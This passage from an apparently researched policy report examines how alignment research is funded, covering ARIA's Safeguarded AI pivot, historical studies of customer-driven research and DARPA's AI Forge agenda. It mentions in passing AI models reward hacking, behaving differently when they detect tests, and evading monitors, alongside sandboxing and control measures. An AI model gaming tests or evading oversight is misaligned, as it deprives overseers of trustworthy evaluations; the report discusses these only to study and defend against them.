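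Fisher said the agreements required the investors to open operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She did not see a huge risk, and thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its money came from. She also thought the rest of the country's research and investment system was responsible for making such companies want to stay.

Drayson worried about who profits from the research, which is not quite the same as whether anyone uses it. If an American company bought a British start-up and put its technology into every data centre, ARIA would have succeeded by Clifford's standard and failed by Drayson's. For alignment research, wide use probably matters more, since a safer training method protects people regardless of where its owner pays tax. But a funder that answers to Parliament has to show some benefit to Britain, which could lead it to favour results that a British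 company can sell.

Clifford had meanwhile taken a job at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. According to McDonald (2026), a letter from the science minister to the Commons committee, officials learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. The appointment became public on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. He is staying as chair until 6 November while the government looks for a successor. Until then he must keep out of decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and ARIA may not agree any partnership with the company.

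The episode showed a problem for any agency without a designated customer, although nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic influenced ARIA's research. Such an agency needs close relations with the companies that might use its work, and those companies hire from the same small group of people who run the agency. DARPA has faced similar problems with defence contractors for decades. For ARIA the problem is most serious in AI, where a few developers could decide whether some of its research has any effect.

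### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple (usually known as davidad), a programme director at ARIA, designed Safeguarded AI, and ARIA published the programme's thesis in early 2024. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work where mistakes are dangerous, with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA later summarised the larger purpose as building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" whose safety people could verify.

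To control an electricity grid, for example, experts helped by AI first build a mathematical model of the grid that includes their uncertainty about it. They then write a specification of what counts as safe, which might be an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. A powerful AI proposes a plan for controlling the grid and supplies a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the plan meets the specification. A much simpler program checks the certificate, and the plan reaches the grid only if the check passes. A monitor then watches for signs that the real grid no longer matches the model, and a backup controller can take over.

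People can check the proof instead of trusting the AI that produced the plan, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. They still have to trust the model and the specification. If a grid model left out the effect of extreme cold, a plan with a valid proof could still lead to a blackout in January.

Dalrymple divided the work into three areas. One group would develop the mathematics and software for writing models and checking proofs. Another would adapt advanced AI models to use those tools. A third would apply the results to problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA planned to give £18 million for the machine-learning work to a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

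The plan relied on two groups of adopters. Companies in regulated industries would use gatekeepers because the guarantees let them automate tasks they otherwise could not. Their success would then help persuade governments and AI developers that nobody should deploy powerful AI without such checks.

ARIA had made some progress with the companies. On 3 September 2025 Gur told MPs that industry would not adopt the technology if it seemed to squash the value of AI, so it had to be "value additive". Dalrymple had therefore looked for businesses that could use AI only with better guarantees. One result was a project between the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca on letting AI control the manufacture of medicines. AstraZeneca could not automate this because nobody understood well enough how the controls would affect the drugs.

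That is still far from a general rule about powerful AI. AstraZeneca would gain a production process it couldn't otherwise have, whereas a developer required to put its newest model behind a gatekeeper would face delay, expense and limits on what it could sell, mostly for other people's benefit. A few successful factories might convince developers that the method works, but wouldn't give them a reason to want it.

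### The pivot of November 2025

Less than three months after that hearing, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were consistent with this. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, so a dedicated team would spend years and £18 million on something AI companies were going to produce anyway.

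The decision was quick. With the deadline for full proposals close, Dalrymple mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not choose none of the proposals. Rowstron asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple agreed, and so did Gur when they called him. In Dalrymple's account, nobody outside the agency had to approve the decision.

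A designated customer might have slowed this down. An army that had planned its own spending around the machine-learning team's results would have had reason to object, and perhaps some power to delay the decision. ARIA's only such commitments were to the teams that had been writing proposals. Having no customer also meant that no outside organisation had a large enough stake in the gatekeeper plan to defend it.

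ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematics and software. Dalrymple had designed these tools for controlling physical systems such as grids and factories. He now wanted a more general toolkit that people could also use to verify software and computer hardware, or to audit groups of AI agents working together. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over private wires now use the internet. He said he chose these applications because AI was likely to change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and because people learn from results faster in information technology than in heavy industry. He also wanted to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

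### The appeal to AI developers

Dalrymple also saw a new way to interest the AI companies. He said they are always looking for difficult tasks to train their next models on, and that ARIA could supply some. It would release its tools as open-source software with examples, such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol.

These tasks are much harder to cheat on than ordinary programming exercises. Developers often train a model to write code by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. The model can learn to "reward hack", or get the reward without doing the job, for instance by writing code that gives the right answer only on the tests. With ARIA's tools, the model would have to supply a proof that its code is correct in every case, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple hoped that models trained this way would become skilled with ARIA's tools, which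 would make the tools more useful to everyone else once the models were on sale.

This is a better way to approach developers than asking them to accept gatekeepers, because it requires little of them and improves their product. They also need no contract with ARIA, so the temporary bar on partnerships with Anthropic would not stop Anthropic from downloading the tools. But the benefit to developers is a more capable model, and a company could train on all of ARIA's examples and then sell the model without a gatekeeper. The safety benefit depends on other people asking the model for proofs and refusing to use work that lacks them.

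There is no public evidence yet that a developer has trained a model on ARIA's tools. Developers rarely publish full lists of their training tasks, so one could train on the tools without ARIA finding out. ARIA could test for this indirectly by checking whether each new commercial model uses ARIA's toolkit better than similar tools from elsewhere.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Ammann had become programme director by May 2026, when ARIA published a second version of the thesis. The new version gives the same explanation for moving the £18 million. It adds that ARIA now thought international agreement on a gatekeeper system was less likely to come in time, which Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview. ARIA would instead work on "societal resilience", which in practice means making important systems harder to break as AI gives more people the means to attack them.

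The tools are still the more intellectually ambitious part of the programme. Ammann compares them to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for most of the world's databases. The teams are looking for a common mathematical language in which people and AI agents can describe systems as different as a computer chip and an epidemic. They are also building software that would let many agents work on proofs at once, and developing ways for a small group of people to check the agents' work. One strand of the work is about how the people affected by a system could have a say in its specification. ARIA had allocated all the money for this part of the programme by May, and the programme ends in late 2027.

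The applications now start with cybersecurity, because ARIA considers the need urgent and the potential unusually strong. ARIA published a £20 million call for proposals on 20 May 2026. It cites recent evidence of the need, including a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The evidence that defenders could respond with proofs is more tentative. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which ordinary commercial models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Those tasks are mostly small and self-contained, whereas an operator needs software that runs for years alongside old equipment.

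ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build pieces of security software and prove their most important properties. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team will spend six weeks building and proving, a separate "red team" will attack the result for a week, and the blue team will spend the last week studying the attacks and agreeing its next target with ARIA. One suggested target is part of an SSH server, the software that lets administrators log in remotely to most of the world's computers.

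Adoption matters much more here than in the four tests Gur described in 2024. ARIA will turn away projects without a believable route to real use. Its staff will introduce teams to operators of critical infrastructure and other likely users, whose knowledge should make the specifications more realistic. ARIA calls their adoption of the software the programme's "ultimate test of success". It particularly wants components that operators can add to existing systems, because they can't easily switch off a power grid to replace its software.

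The terms are also designed to stop a team from sitting on its results. Teams own the software they build but must publish all their specifications and proofs so that others can check them. If a team has done nothing to sell or deploy its system within a year of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. Normally, a designated customer would press the team to deliver.

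AI developers are also possible beneficiaries. The call invites work on the software and hardware that run trained models for customers. Verified components could protect the models' weights from theft and stop one customer from seeing another's data. Developers and cloud companies already have commercial reasons to want both protections. Theft of weights is also a serious safety concern, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but securing a model against outsiders does not make the model itself behave safely.

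ARIA reopened the call on 4 September 2026, with quarterly reviews and a first cut-off of 31 October. It has not yet announced the teams it chose from the first round, so operators have no verified product to accept or refuse.

### Did the programme adapt, or follow its users?

ARIA says the programme adapted because AI improved faster than expected. A more sceptical reading is that the programme could not find users for gatekeepers, so it moved to a field where it could find users.

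ARIA's explanation for cancelling the machine-learning work is convincing. The agency is supposed to fund things that would not happen without it, and Dalrymple had good reason to think that the companies would soon build what he had planned to buy. ARIA spent the £18 million on the most theoretical part of the programme, which has no obvious buyer. This supports the explanation, because an agency looking for customers would hardly have chosen that part.

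Faster progress explains the end of the gatekeeper campaign much less well, because a reliable way to restrict the deployment of powerful AI becomes more urgent if that AI is arriving sooner. Faster progress could still count against the campaign if a slow international process would finish too late to be useful, which seems to be what ARIA means by "timely" consensus, but that depends on a judgement about adopters. The governments and developers whose agreement the plan required did not seem likely to give it soon enough, so ARIA chose work that could succeed without them. To that extent, the sceptical reading is what ARIA itself wrote in May.

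Cybersecurity fits both explanations. Attacks are getting easier, proofs are getting easier to produce, and Dalrymple's point about faster feedback would hold even if there were no buyers. Banks, utilities and defence ministries also already spend heavily on cybersecurity. The people running the programme were thinking about users before the pivot, since the AstraZeneca project came before it.

ARIA's need to justify itself may have added to the pressure. Clifford warned the Lords in 2024 that an agency like his would always be tempted to seek quick wins to keep its support. In September 2026 Fisher told them that ARIA, unlike DARPA, "still has to prove its existence". Verified software that survives a professional attack would be much easier to show to a minister than a slow change in international opinion.

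The change probably makes it more likely that someone will use the results, and it may well make Britain safer. But the original programme was meant to find ways for society to restrict what powerful AI does once it is deployed, whereas the blue teams will mainly protect computers from attacks by people and AI systems. Verified barriers might one day help to contain an AI system too, though that is no longer the main purpose of the applied work.

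Internal records from late 2025 would be the most direct evidence of ARIA's reasons. If they showed that Ammann and Dalrymple had given up on the gatekeeper campaign before seeing the new capability measurements, adopters probably mattered more than ARIA's public account suggests. Outsiders can't demand those records because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act. Although ARIA publishes far more than the law requires, it chooses what to publish.

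If ARIA explains its choices, the blue-team awards will show whether it follows its users when deciding what to fund. A good test would be an application to build something that would protect a great many people but has no likely operator, such as a component for old equipment whose owners can't afford to upgrade. Rejecting such work in favour of smaller improvements for companies ready to buy would show that ARIA is following its users.

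In its plans for 2027, ARIA expects to move from software to power systems, transport and medical devices as AI gets better at producing proofs, and is considering another call for applications. These plans offer another test of whether technical progress explains ARIA's choices. It would not explain them if the proofs became feasible and the programme stayed in cybersecurity because the buyers are there, or if governments became more willing to agree on limits for powerful AI and ARIA still did not pursue the gatekeeper plan.

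## Does research do better when its customer sets the task?

DARPA and ARIA each ran their programmes only once, so nobody can say what the same research would have produced with a different customer, or with none. Other fields offer better evidence, which suggests that customers are good at identifying problems but much worse at specifying what researchers should build to solve them.

### Britain turns its departments into customers

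In 1971 the British government asked Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at Shell, how it should organise the science it paid for. He proposed the *customer-contractor principle*, under which a customer for applied research would say what it wanted, a contractor would do the work if it could, and the customer would pay. Some departments already bought research this way. As The Spectator (1971) explained, Rothschild wanted to make it the general rule by moving large sums from the research councils, which scientists largely ran, to the matching government departments. The departments would, at least at first, pay the councils to do their research.

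Ministries are poorly suited to being customers for science because few of their officials can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. Rothschild therefore wanted each department to have a chief scientist to act as customer on its behalf (Parker, 2016, *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*). Basic research would stay with the research councils. He also proposed a surcharge on contracts, averaging about 10 per cent, to pay for general research that no department had ordered.

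Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, told MPs that the government wanted to apply the principle to all the applied research it sponsored (Hansard, 1971). In 1972 ministers decided to move about £20 million a year from the agricultural, medical and environmental research councils, in stages over three years. The Medical Research Council (MRC) was to lose about £5.5 million, roughly a quarter of its budget.

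Medical scientists protested loudly, but one of the best arguments against the reform was a short parliamentary answer. An MP asked how often in the past five years the MRC had refused to do a specific project for the health ministry. Hansard (1971) records Thatcher's reply as "None, Sir." The MP then asked why any change was needed. The council had apparently done everything the ministry asked, so the ministry didn't seem to need control of the money to get its cooperation. But the ministry may have asked for very little, either because it expected to be turned down or because it didn't know what to ask for.

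The second explanation fits what happened next. On 1 April 1981 the health departments gave all the transferred money back to the MRC, which no other department did (Davies 2018, *Rothschild reversed*). They decided this less than a year after a review of Rothschild's system had recommended keeping it, with no exception for medical research. The usual explanation is that the health department had a budget for biomedical research but too few people who could decide what to buy with it. Its officials could describe a problem in hospitals or nursing and commission a study of it, but they could not tell a laboratory which questions about viruses or cell membranes to pursue. As a result, many of their contracts paid for work the MRC's scientists had suggested themselves, and added paperwork. In return for the money, the MRC agreed to give more attention to the health service's needs.

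This is good evidence that one customer found the role unrewarding, but weak evidence about the research itself, because nobody had planned a comparison. The Spectator had suggested trying the principle in some fields and not others, which would have provided one. In March 1977 a speaker in the House of Lords said that most people now thought the contract system was a good idea, but he still asked whether it was reducing waste (Hansard, 1977).

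### Project Hindsight

The Pentagon had already tried to measure what customers contribute to research. In 1965 its research director, Harold Brown, ordered a study of where the technology in modern weapons had come from. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft.

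Teams of military scientists and engineers compared most of these with an older system that did roughly the same job, and looked for anything in the new one that depended on recent research. They asked the engineers who had used an idea where they got it, then asked that person the same question, and continued until they reached whoever had first thought of it. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months per system. Together they documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

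The teams classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. More than 85 per cent of the technology events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that 0.3 per cent of all events came from *undirected* research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to meet a stated need. The Pentagon had directly funded 85 per cent of the events, a much larger share than its part in the nation's research spending. Weapons are likely to contain a lot of research paid for by the department that buys them, so these figures support customer pull less strongly than they appear to.

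The same data show that customers can badly misjudge what they need. The Pentagon began developing the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 aircraft after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed that it did not. For Minuteman II, about 60 per cent of the events happened after development began. Engineers had extrapolated from experience, and discovered what research they needed only when the extrapolation failed.

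Some of the most useful research came from the Navaho, a long-range cruise missile that lost out to ballistic missiles before it could enter service. The teams traced guidance systems, airborne computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines in later weapons back to it. Isenson concluded that the Pentagon should sometimes develop demanding prototypes with no intention of producing them, and give the project director as much technical freedom as possible. He also thought that scientists and engineers in a field should plan research that was cheap and widely applicable, while the designers of a particular system should have more control over expensive work that only they could use.

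### Why TRACES reached the opposite conclusion

Hindsight alarmed university scientists because it seemed to show that the Pentagon was wasting its money on basic research. The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund such research, paid for another study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces the histories of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (which computers used for memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). About 70 per cent of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, done without a practical purpose in mind.

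Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams generally stopped at 1945, although they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and the non-mission research it traced peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For a missile designed in 1957, that peak would have fallen between 1927 and 1937, mostly before 1935, the earliest year Hindsight accepted.

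Hindsight was much more likely to count research that was put to use quickly. By its own figures, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A discovery made out of curiosity in 1946 might therefore not have influenced a weapon until 1966, by which time engineers had already designed nearly all the systems in the study.

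Counting from an earlier date would have changed the result even for technology. Hindsight traced fewer than 16 per cent of its technology events to science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. An engineer who used James Clerk Maxwell's equations to design a radar was relying on undirected research, but that research was almost a century old and so wasn't counted. Isenson recognised this. He thought that basic research helped weapons designers mainly through their university education, and that only someone who knew the physics of electrons in solids would have invented the transistor.

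Besides the look-back period, Hindsight and TRACES differed in the innovations they chose and how they classified research. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, so one would expect a lot of science in their history. Some work that Hindsight classed as technology, such as developing a new material, could count as non-mission research in TRACES. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its funder.

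The two studies also share two weaknesses. Both gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counts for no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Isenson defended equal weighting for a single weapon, arguing that a guidance computer with excellent transistors is useless if its other parts are too large or unreliable. But a research agency wants to know which work to fund, and a transistor that goes into every later computer is worth far more to it. Both studies also started from successes, so neither count would have changed if customers had ordered a thousand projects that came to nothing, or if scientists had followed their curiosity into a thousand dead ends. This method can show where the ingredients of finished products came from, but not which kind of research is more likely to succeed.

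### The Air Force lets companies choose the topic

A better test compares projects that were similar from the start. The US Air Force made one possible when it changed part of its Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which gives small companies research contracts. It had always told applicants what it wanted, often in great detail, as when one topic asked for a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches.

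Companies that win contracts are probably better than companies that lose, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would exaggerate the value of winning. The economists instead compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Three officials scored each proposal independently, one each on technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals within each competition and funded them from the top until the money ran out. The last winner and the first loser were usually about equally good, so a large difference in their later results was probably due to the award. Luck played a part in the ranking, since 81 per cent of applicants had at least one score that would have suited a proposal on the other side of the funding cutoff.

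The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. The economists followed them until January 2023 and estimated, in percentage points, how much winning changed the chance of various outcomes.

| Later outcome | Winning an open award | Winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 points | No clear effect (the estimate is a fall of 8.6 points) |
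| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No clear effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | A fall, on weak evidence |
| Patent of above-average originality | Up 7 points | No clear effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No clear effect | A rise, on weak evidence |

An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a specified topic. Even so, the open award did more for the company and, judging by later contracts, for the military. Winners of specified awards tended to return for more small SBIR awards. The Air Force doesn't want this, because the military can adopt a technology developed under SBIR only through a later contract of a different kind.

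Open competitions may have had better results partly because they attracted different companies, which were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley and to have venture capital already. But the difference remained when the economists looked only at 507 companies that had first applied for a specified topic and later for an open one. In that group, an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Among the specified topics, the vaguer ones also led to more patents than the narrow ones. Both results suggest that the freedom to choose the project mattered in itself.

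There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The main estimates have wide ranges of uncertainty. A later contract also counts as adoption even if it is for a different technology, because the records link contracts to companies rather than to projects, and a contract does not mean the technology is regularly used. One of the economists worked for the Air Force and another had an unpaid government post for the study. These roles gave them access to confidential scores but also ties to the organisation whose reform they were judging.

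The open competition also involved customers. Applicants had to find someone in the Air Force who might want their technology and show that it could be useful to them. Many were adapting a product they were already developing for private buyers. The study therefore compares a customer who writes the specification with one who considers proposals, and does not test research that has no customer.

### ARPA-E has no buyer

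The closest available evidence on that comes from energy. The US Department of Energy funds research on batteries, solar cells and power grids but buys little of what results. Howell found in 2017 that grants from the department's SBIR programme had large positive effects on companies, which the Air Force's specified awards did not. The programme's topics are broad, such as one in 2022 on rare earth elements and critical minerals. Small companies could therefore benefit from public research money even when no department was waiting to buy the result.

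ARPA-E, which the department runs on DARPA's model, takes bigger technical risks. Its customers would have to be utilities, manufacturers and investors, and it employs advisers to help research teams find them. The National Academies reviewed it for Congress in 2017, about seven years after its first projects began. Roughly a quarter of its project teams had attracted further funding, about half had published in peer-reviewed journals and about 13 per cent had obtained patents. The reviewers thought the agency was making progress and did not need reform, but that it was too early for it to have changed the energy system, since new energy technologies usually take decades to spread.

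Those percentages have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of this would have happened without ARPA-E. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared start-ups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy start-ups. The winners produced patents at about twice the rate of similar companies. But they had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, staying in business, or reaching a sale or stock-market listing.

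Together with the Air Force results, this suggests that a buyer matters most after the research has worked. Open awards helped companies raise private money as well as win contracts, and Howell and colleagues think this was partly because companies could show investors that a very large customer was interested. An ARPA-E start-up could show investors a patent, but it still had to persuade a cautious utility to try something new. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Goldstein's sample included only about 25 ARPA-E start-ups and many investors abandoned clean energy in the years after 2010, which would have hurt even companies with excellent technology.

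### Which findings carry over to alignment

The finding most likely to apply to an alignment agency is that a customer should describe a problem and leave the solution open. In Hindsight, most useful technology followed a clearly defined problem, and in the Air Force, detailed specifications did little good. For example, a frontier AI developer might tell the agency that its models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The agency could then invite any approach to detecting or preventing this. If it let the developer order a particular monitoring tool instead, it might get a slightly better version of something the developer was going to build anyway.

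The size of the Air Force effect probably doesn't carry over to alignment. The Air Force's open competitions worked partly because thousands of companies had commercial technology that the military didn't know about. This is true of some alignment work, since companies already sell software for monitoring AI systems and checking code, but they have no comparable stock of theory about how training gives a system its goals. An open competition for that theory would have to pay people to start from almost nothing. ARPA-E is probably a better guide for this kind of work, and it suggests that an alignment agency could expect good research but should not assume that anyone would use it.

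The health department's experience suggests that a research customer needs expertise. A regulator with no machine-learning staff could control the budget for alignment research and still approve whatever its contractors proposed. Rothschild's solution was to appoint a chief scientist, but that was not enough in health. The AI Security Institute has its own technical staff, so it would be much better able to judge the research it was buying.

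The lessons people draw from these time lags depend on how soon they expect very powerful AI. Someone who expects it within five years has little use for research that takes 20 years to reach an application, and even Hindsight's nine years for directed basic research would be too slow. That is a serious argument for working on problems developers have now. But the weapons engineers could move fast because they had a century of physics to draw on. If alignment has no equivalent, customers may keep asking for tools that nobody knows how to build, and cutting theory to meet their requests would make this worse. AI may shorten the lags by doing more of the research, but it could also shorten the time available.

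None of the outcomes in these studies would be a good measure of success for an alignment agency. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, whereas a safer training method does the most good if every developer copies it. Venture capitalists look for profit, so they would favour alignment work that also improves a product. Later contracts are a better measure because they show that someone wanted the result, but a company might also buy a tool because it makes a model look safe. Some valuable results would have no buyer. For example, a proof that a popular monitoring method fails against a model that has information about it could prevent a disaster, but the company selling the method would not want the proof published.

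Testers can measure some tools directly. They can plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether an interpretability tool finds it, or give a model a chance to deceive its user before and after a new kind of training. These tests measure whether a method works under known conditions, but they can't measure the harm it prevents in real use, especially if that harm has never happened.

An alignment agency could still copy the Air Force study's design by keeping the scores of rejected proposals and checking a few years later which ideas, funded or not, other organisations had adopted. The records would cost almost nothing to keep. But an agency that funds a few dozen teams would need many years to collect enough cases, since the study's estimates were uncertain even with more than 2,000 companies.

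## What would defence and intelligence agencies ask of alignment research?

Defence and intelligence agencies would probably pay for much alignment research. They want AI systems that follow the operator's intent and keep working under attack, but they have shown much less interest in limiting what the operator may have those systems do. The best current evidence is AI Forge, which DARPA launched with NSF and CAISI in June 2026, because its organisers wrote down the problems they want solved.

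### How AI Forge chose its problems

The White House set the programme's three themes (interpretability, control and resistance to attack) and told DARPA to lead the work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to choose specific problems within those themes. Eight frontier AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, sets out the fifteen challenges they agreed on.

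Universities will lead the research, but Matthew Marge, who runs the programme for DARPA, does not list them among the workshop's participants in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). The only civilian public bodies he lists are NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. The agenda is therefore mostly a consensus between companies that build AI and agencies that want to use it, which usually leaves out whatever the parties disagree about. By the end of February the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open conflict over what the military may do with AI, a question the guide does not mention.

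Defence and intelligence agencies will also help to run the programme. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, lists thirteen government sponsors in *About AI Forge*. Eleven are military or intelligence bodies, including Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF picks the projects. According to NSF, the intelligence community will supply use cases. Marge's plan also includes "transition targets" alongside demonstrations and prototypes, so DARPA is thinking about adopters from the start.

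AI companies are potential users of the research too. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA offers them national security "credibility", a chance to shape how AI systems are verified, and help from university researchers. In return, it hopes they will provide computing power and access to their models.

### What the fifteen challenges ask for

Most of the agenda would suit a civilian alignment programme. The sorting below is a judgement, and several challenges could reasonably go in another row.

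| Kind of problem | AI Forge challenges | Reason for placing them here |
|---|---|---|
| General safety problems | Causal interpretability; tracing failures that build up over many steps; automated interpretability; interpretability of AI agents; verifiable steerability; secure sandboxes; evaluations that predict real behaviour; resilience to corrupted training data | Developers and civilian testers have the same problems |
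| Problems shaped by military use | Tracking the origin of AI components; correcting a system while it runs; defence against attackers who adapt; groups of agents that an enemy has partly taken over; benchmarks for resistance to attack | Civilians could use the results, but the need for speed, an active enemy or official certification sets the terms |
| Extensions of what AI can do | Evaluating AI for scientific discovery; secure continual learning | Success would let people use AI for more tasks, or with fewer restrictions |

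The general problems include some of the hardest in the field. Many interpretability methods can show that a feature inside a model was active when the model made a decision, but not that the feature caused the decision. DARPA wants methods that identify the cause and predict what the same mechanism will do under stress. It also wants evaluations that models can't cheat by recognising a test. It proposes to disrupt the test environment while the model is working, look for deception, and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance.

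The sandboxing challenge is close to what alignment researchers mean by AI control. The aim is to strictly limit what an untrusted AI agent can do and which information it can pass on. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, while monitors review the rest afterwards or check a sample.

In the challenges shaped by military use, the enemy is usually a person or another AI system. One challenge is how a group of agents could still achieve its main objective after an enemy has taken over some of its members. Another is how to defend against an AI attacker that makes thousands of attempts a second. A bank might want solutions to both, but neither challenge addresses the possibility that the defender's own AI has the wrong goals.

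The challenge on scientific discovery is partly a safety problem, since DARPA wants ways to check scientific results that go beyond human expertise. Alignment researchers worry a great deal about a version of this problem, which they call "scalable oversight". But DARPA also says it intends the challenge to advance AI systems that plan and carry out research themselves.

### Operator intent, missions and continual learning

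DARPA defines AI control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", but often replaces "human" with "operator" in the individual challenges. The sandboxing challenge, for example, describes misalignment as an agent's learned goals diverging from operator intent. By that definition, a system that refused an order because carrying it out would kill civilians could count as misaligned.

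Like the military, many civilian researchers define alignment as getting a system to do what its operator wants, because even that is unsolved and seems necessary for anything more ambitious. But their operators are different. A company's customers use its models under terms the company writes, and usually under a legal system that can punish them for misuse. An army has its own legal duties, but outsiders can see much less of what it does, and it uses force as part of its job.

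In its guide, DARPA also repeatedly asks for safety measures that do not interfere with the mission. Sandboxes should contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and the challenge on correcting a running system has almost the same condition. Developers have a similar concern about their products, and few people would adopt a control that makes a system useless. But a research team that took the condition literally would have to reject a method that made the system 20 per cent slower, even if it prevented most disasters. DARPA does allow some trade-offs in the details. It wants models to recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high, which would sometimes slow a mission down.

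Customers' influence on research is clearest in the challenge on continual learning, where a system keeps learning from new data after people have started using it. DARPA says that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. There is good reason to want a system that adapts within hours when an enemy jams radios or changes tactics. But continual learning also weakens much of the evidence that a system is safe, because the system may behave differently two months after passing its tests. A neutral alignment agency would want to know when, if ever, the benefits outweigh the risks. AI Forge's researchers start from DARPA's answer and work on one group of risks, those from enemies who tamper with the data.

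### What the agenda leaves out

None of the fifteen challenges asks:

- how a system should respond to an unlawful order, or to operators who disagree with each other;
- how to protect people who are neither operators nor enemies, such as civilians near a battle;
- who should decide what goals an AI system may have, and whether the public gets a say;
- how to stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power;
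- how rival countries could check that each is keeping to agreed limits on military AI.

DARPA could fairly reply that courts, generals and diplomats should settle most of these questions, but several have technical parts that need research. A system can't refuse unlawful orders unless it can recognise them, and a treaty on military AI would need a way to verify what a model can do without revealing how it works.

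Other DARPA programmes do deal with values, sometimes specifically those of decision-makers. In April 2026, the defence contractor CoVar announced a DARPA contract to build software that would help align AI with the "personalities and considerations" of important decision-makers (CoVar, 2026). CoVar had previously worked on ASIMOV, a DARPA programme on how to measure whether autonomous systems can handle ethically difficult situations. DARPA is therefore willing to pay for research on military ethics, even though AI Forge's agenda contains none.

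AI Forge also focuses less on why alignment fails than some charitable funders do. Schmidt Sciences, for example, wants to understand why models that have gone through developers' safety training still learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions. AI Forge's challenge on steerability describes the same failure, but concentrates on building models that detect their own uncertainty and defer to people. That might produce a useful method sooner, but if nobody understands why the method works on today's models, it could stop working on later ones.

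### What has happened since June

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. Each could then propose one project lasting up to a year, with a cap of $1.5 million per project in the initial round, according to GovSignals. A Department of War statement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, mentions $40 million for AI Forge as part of a wider agreement with NSF. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the cap.

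The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The website listed 129 participating institutions that month but no active projects or published results. DARPA does not appear to have named any winners since. Projects last a year, so most results are unlikely before late 2027.

DARPA promised to revise the agenda every six months, and it has already changed. By October, GovSignals showed a second version with nine challenges instead of fifteen and a fourth theme, assurance. One new challenge is controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own, which many alignment researchers consider one of the most serious risks. Continual learning no longer has its own heading. But the military emphasis is, if anything, stronger. Three of the four questions that introduce the themes mention a mission, and the one on control is about how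 to keep "effective authority over agents" as mission objectives change.

### AICRAFT and the argument over military money

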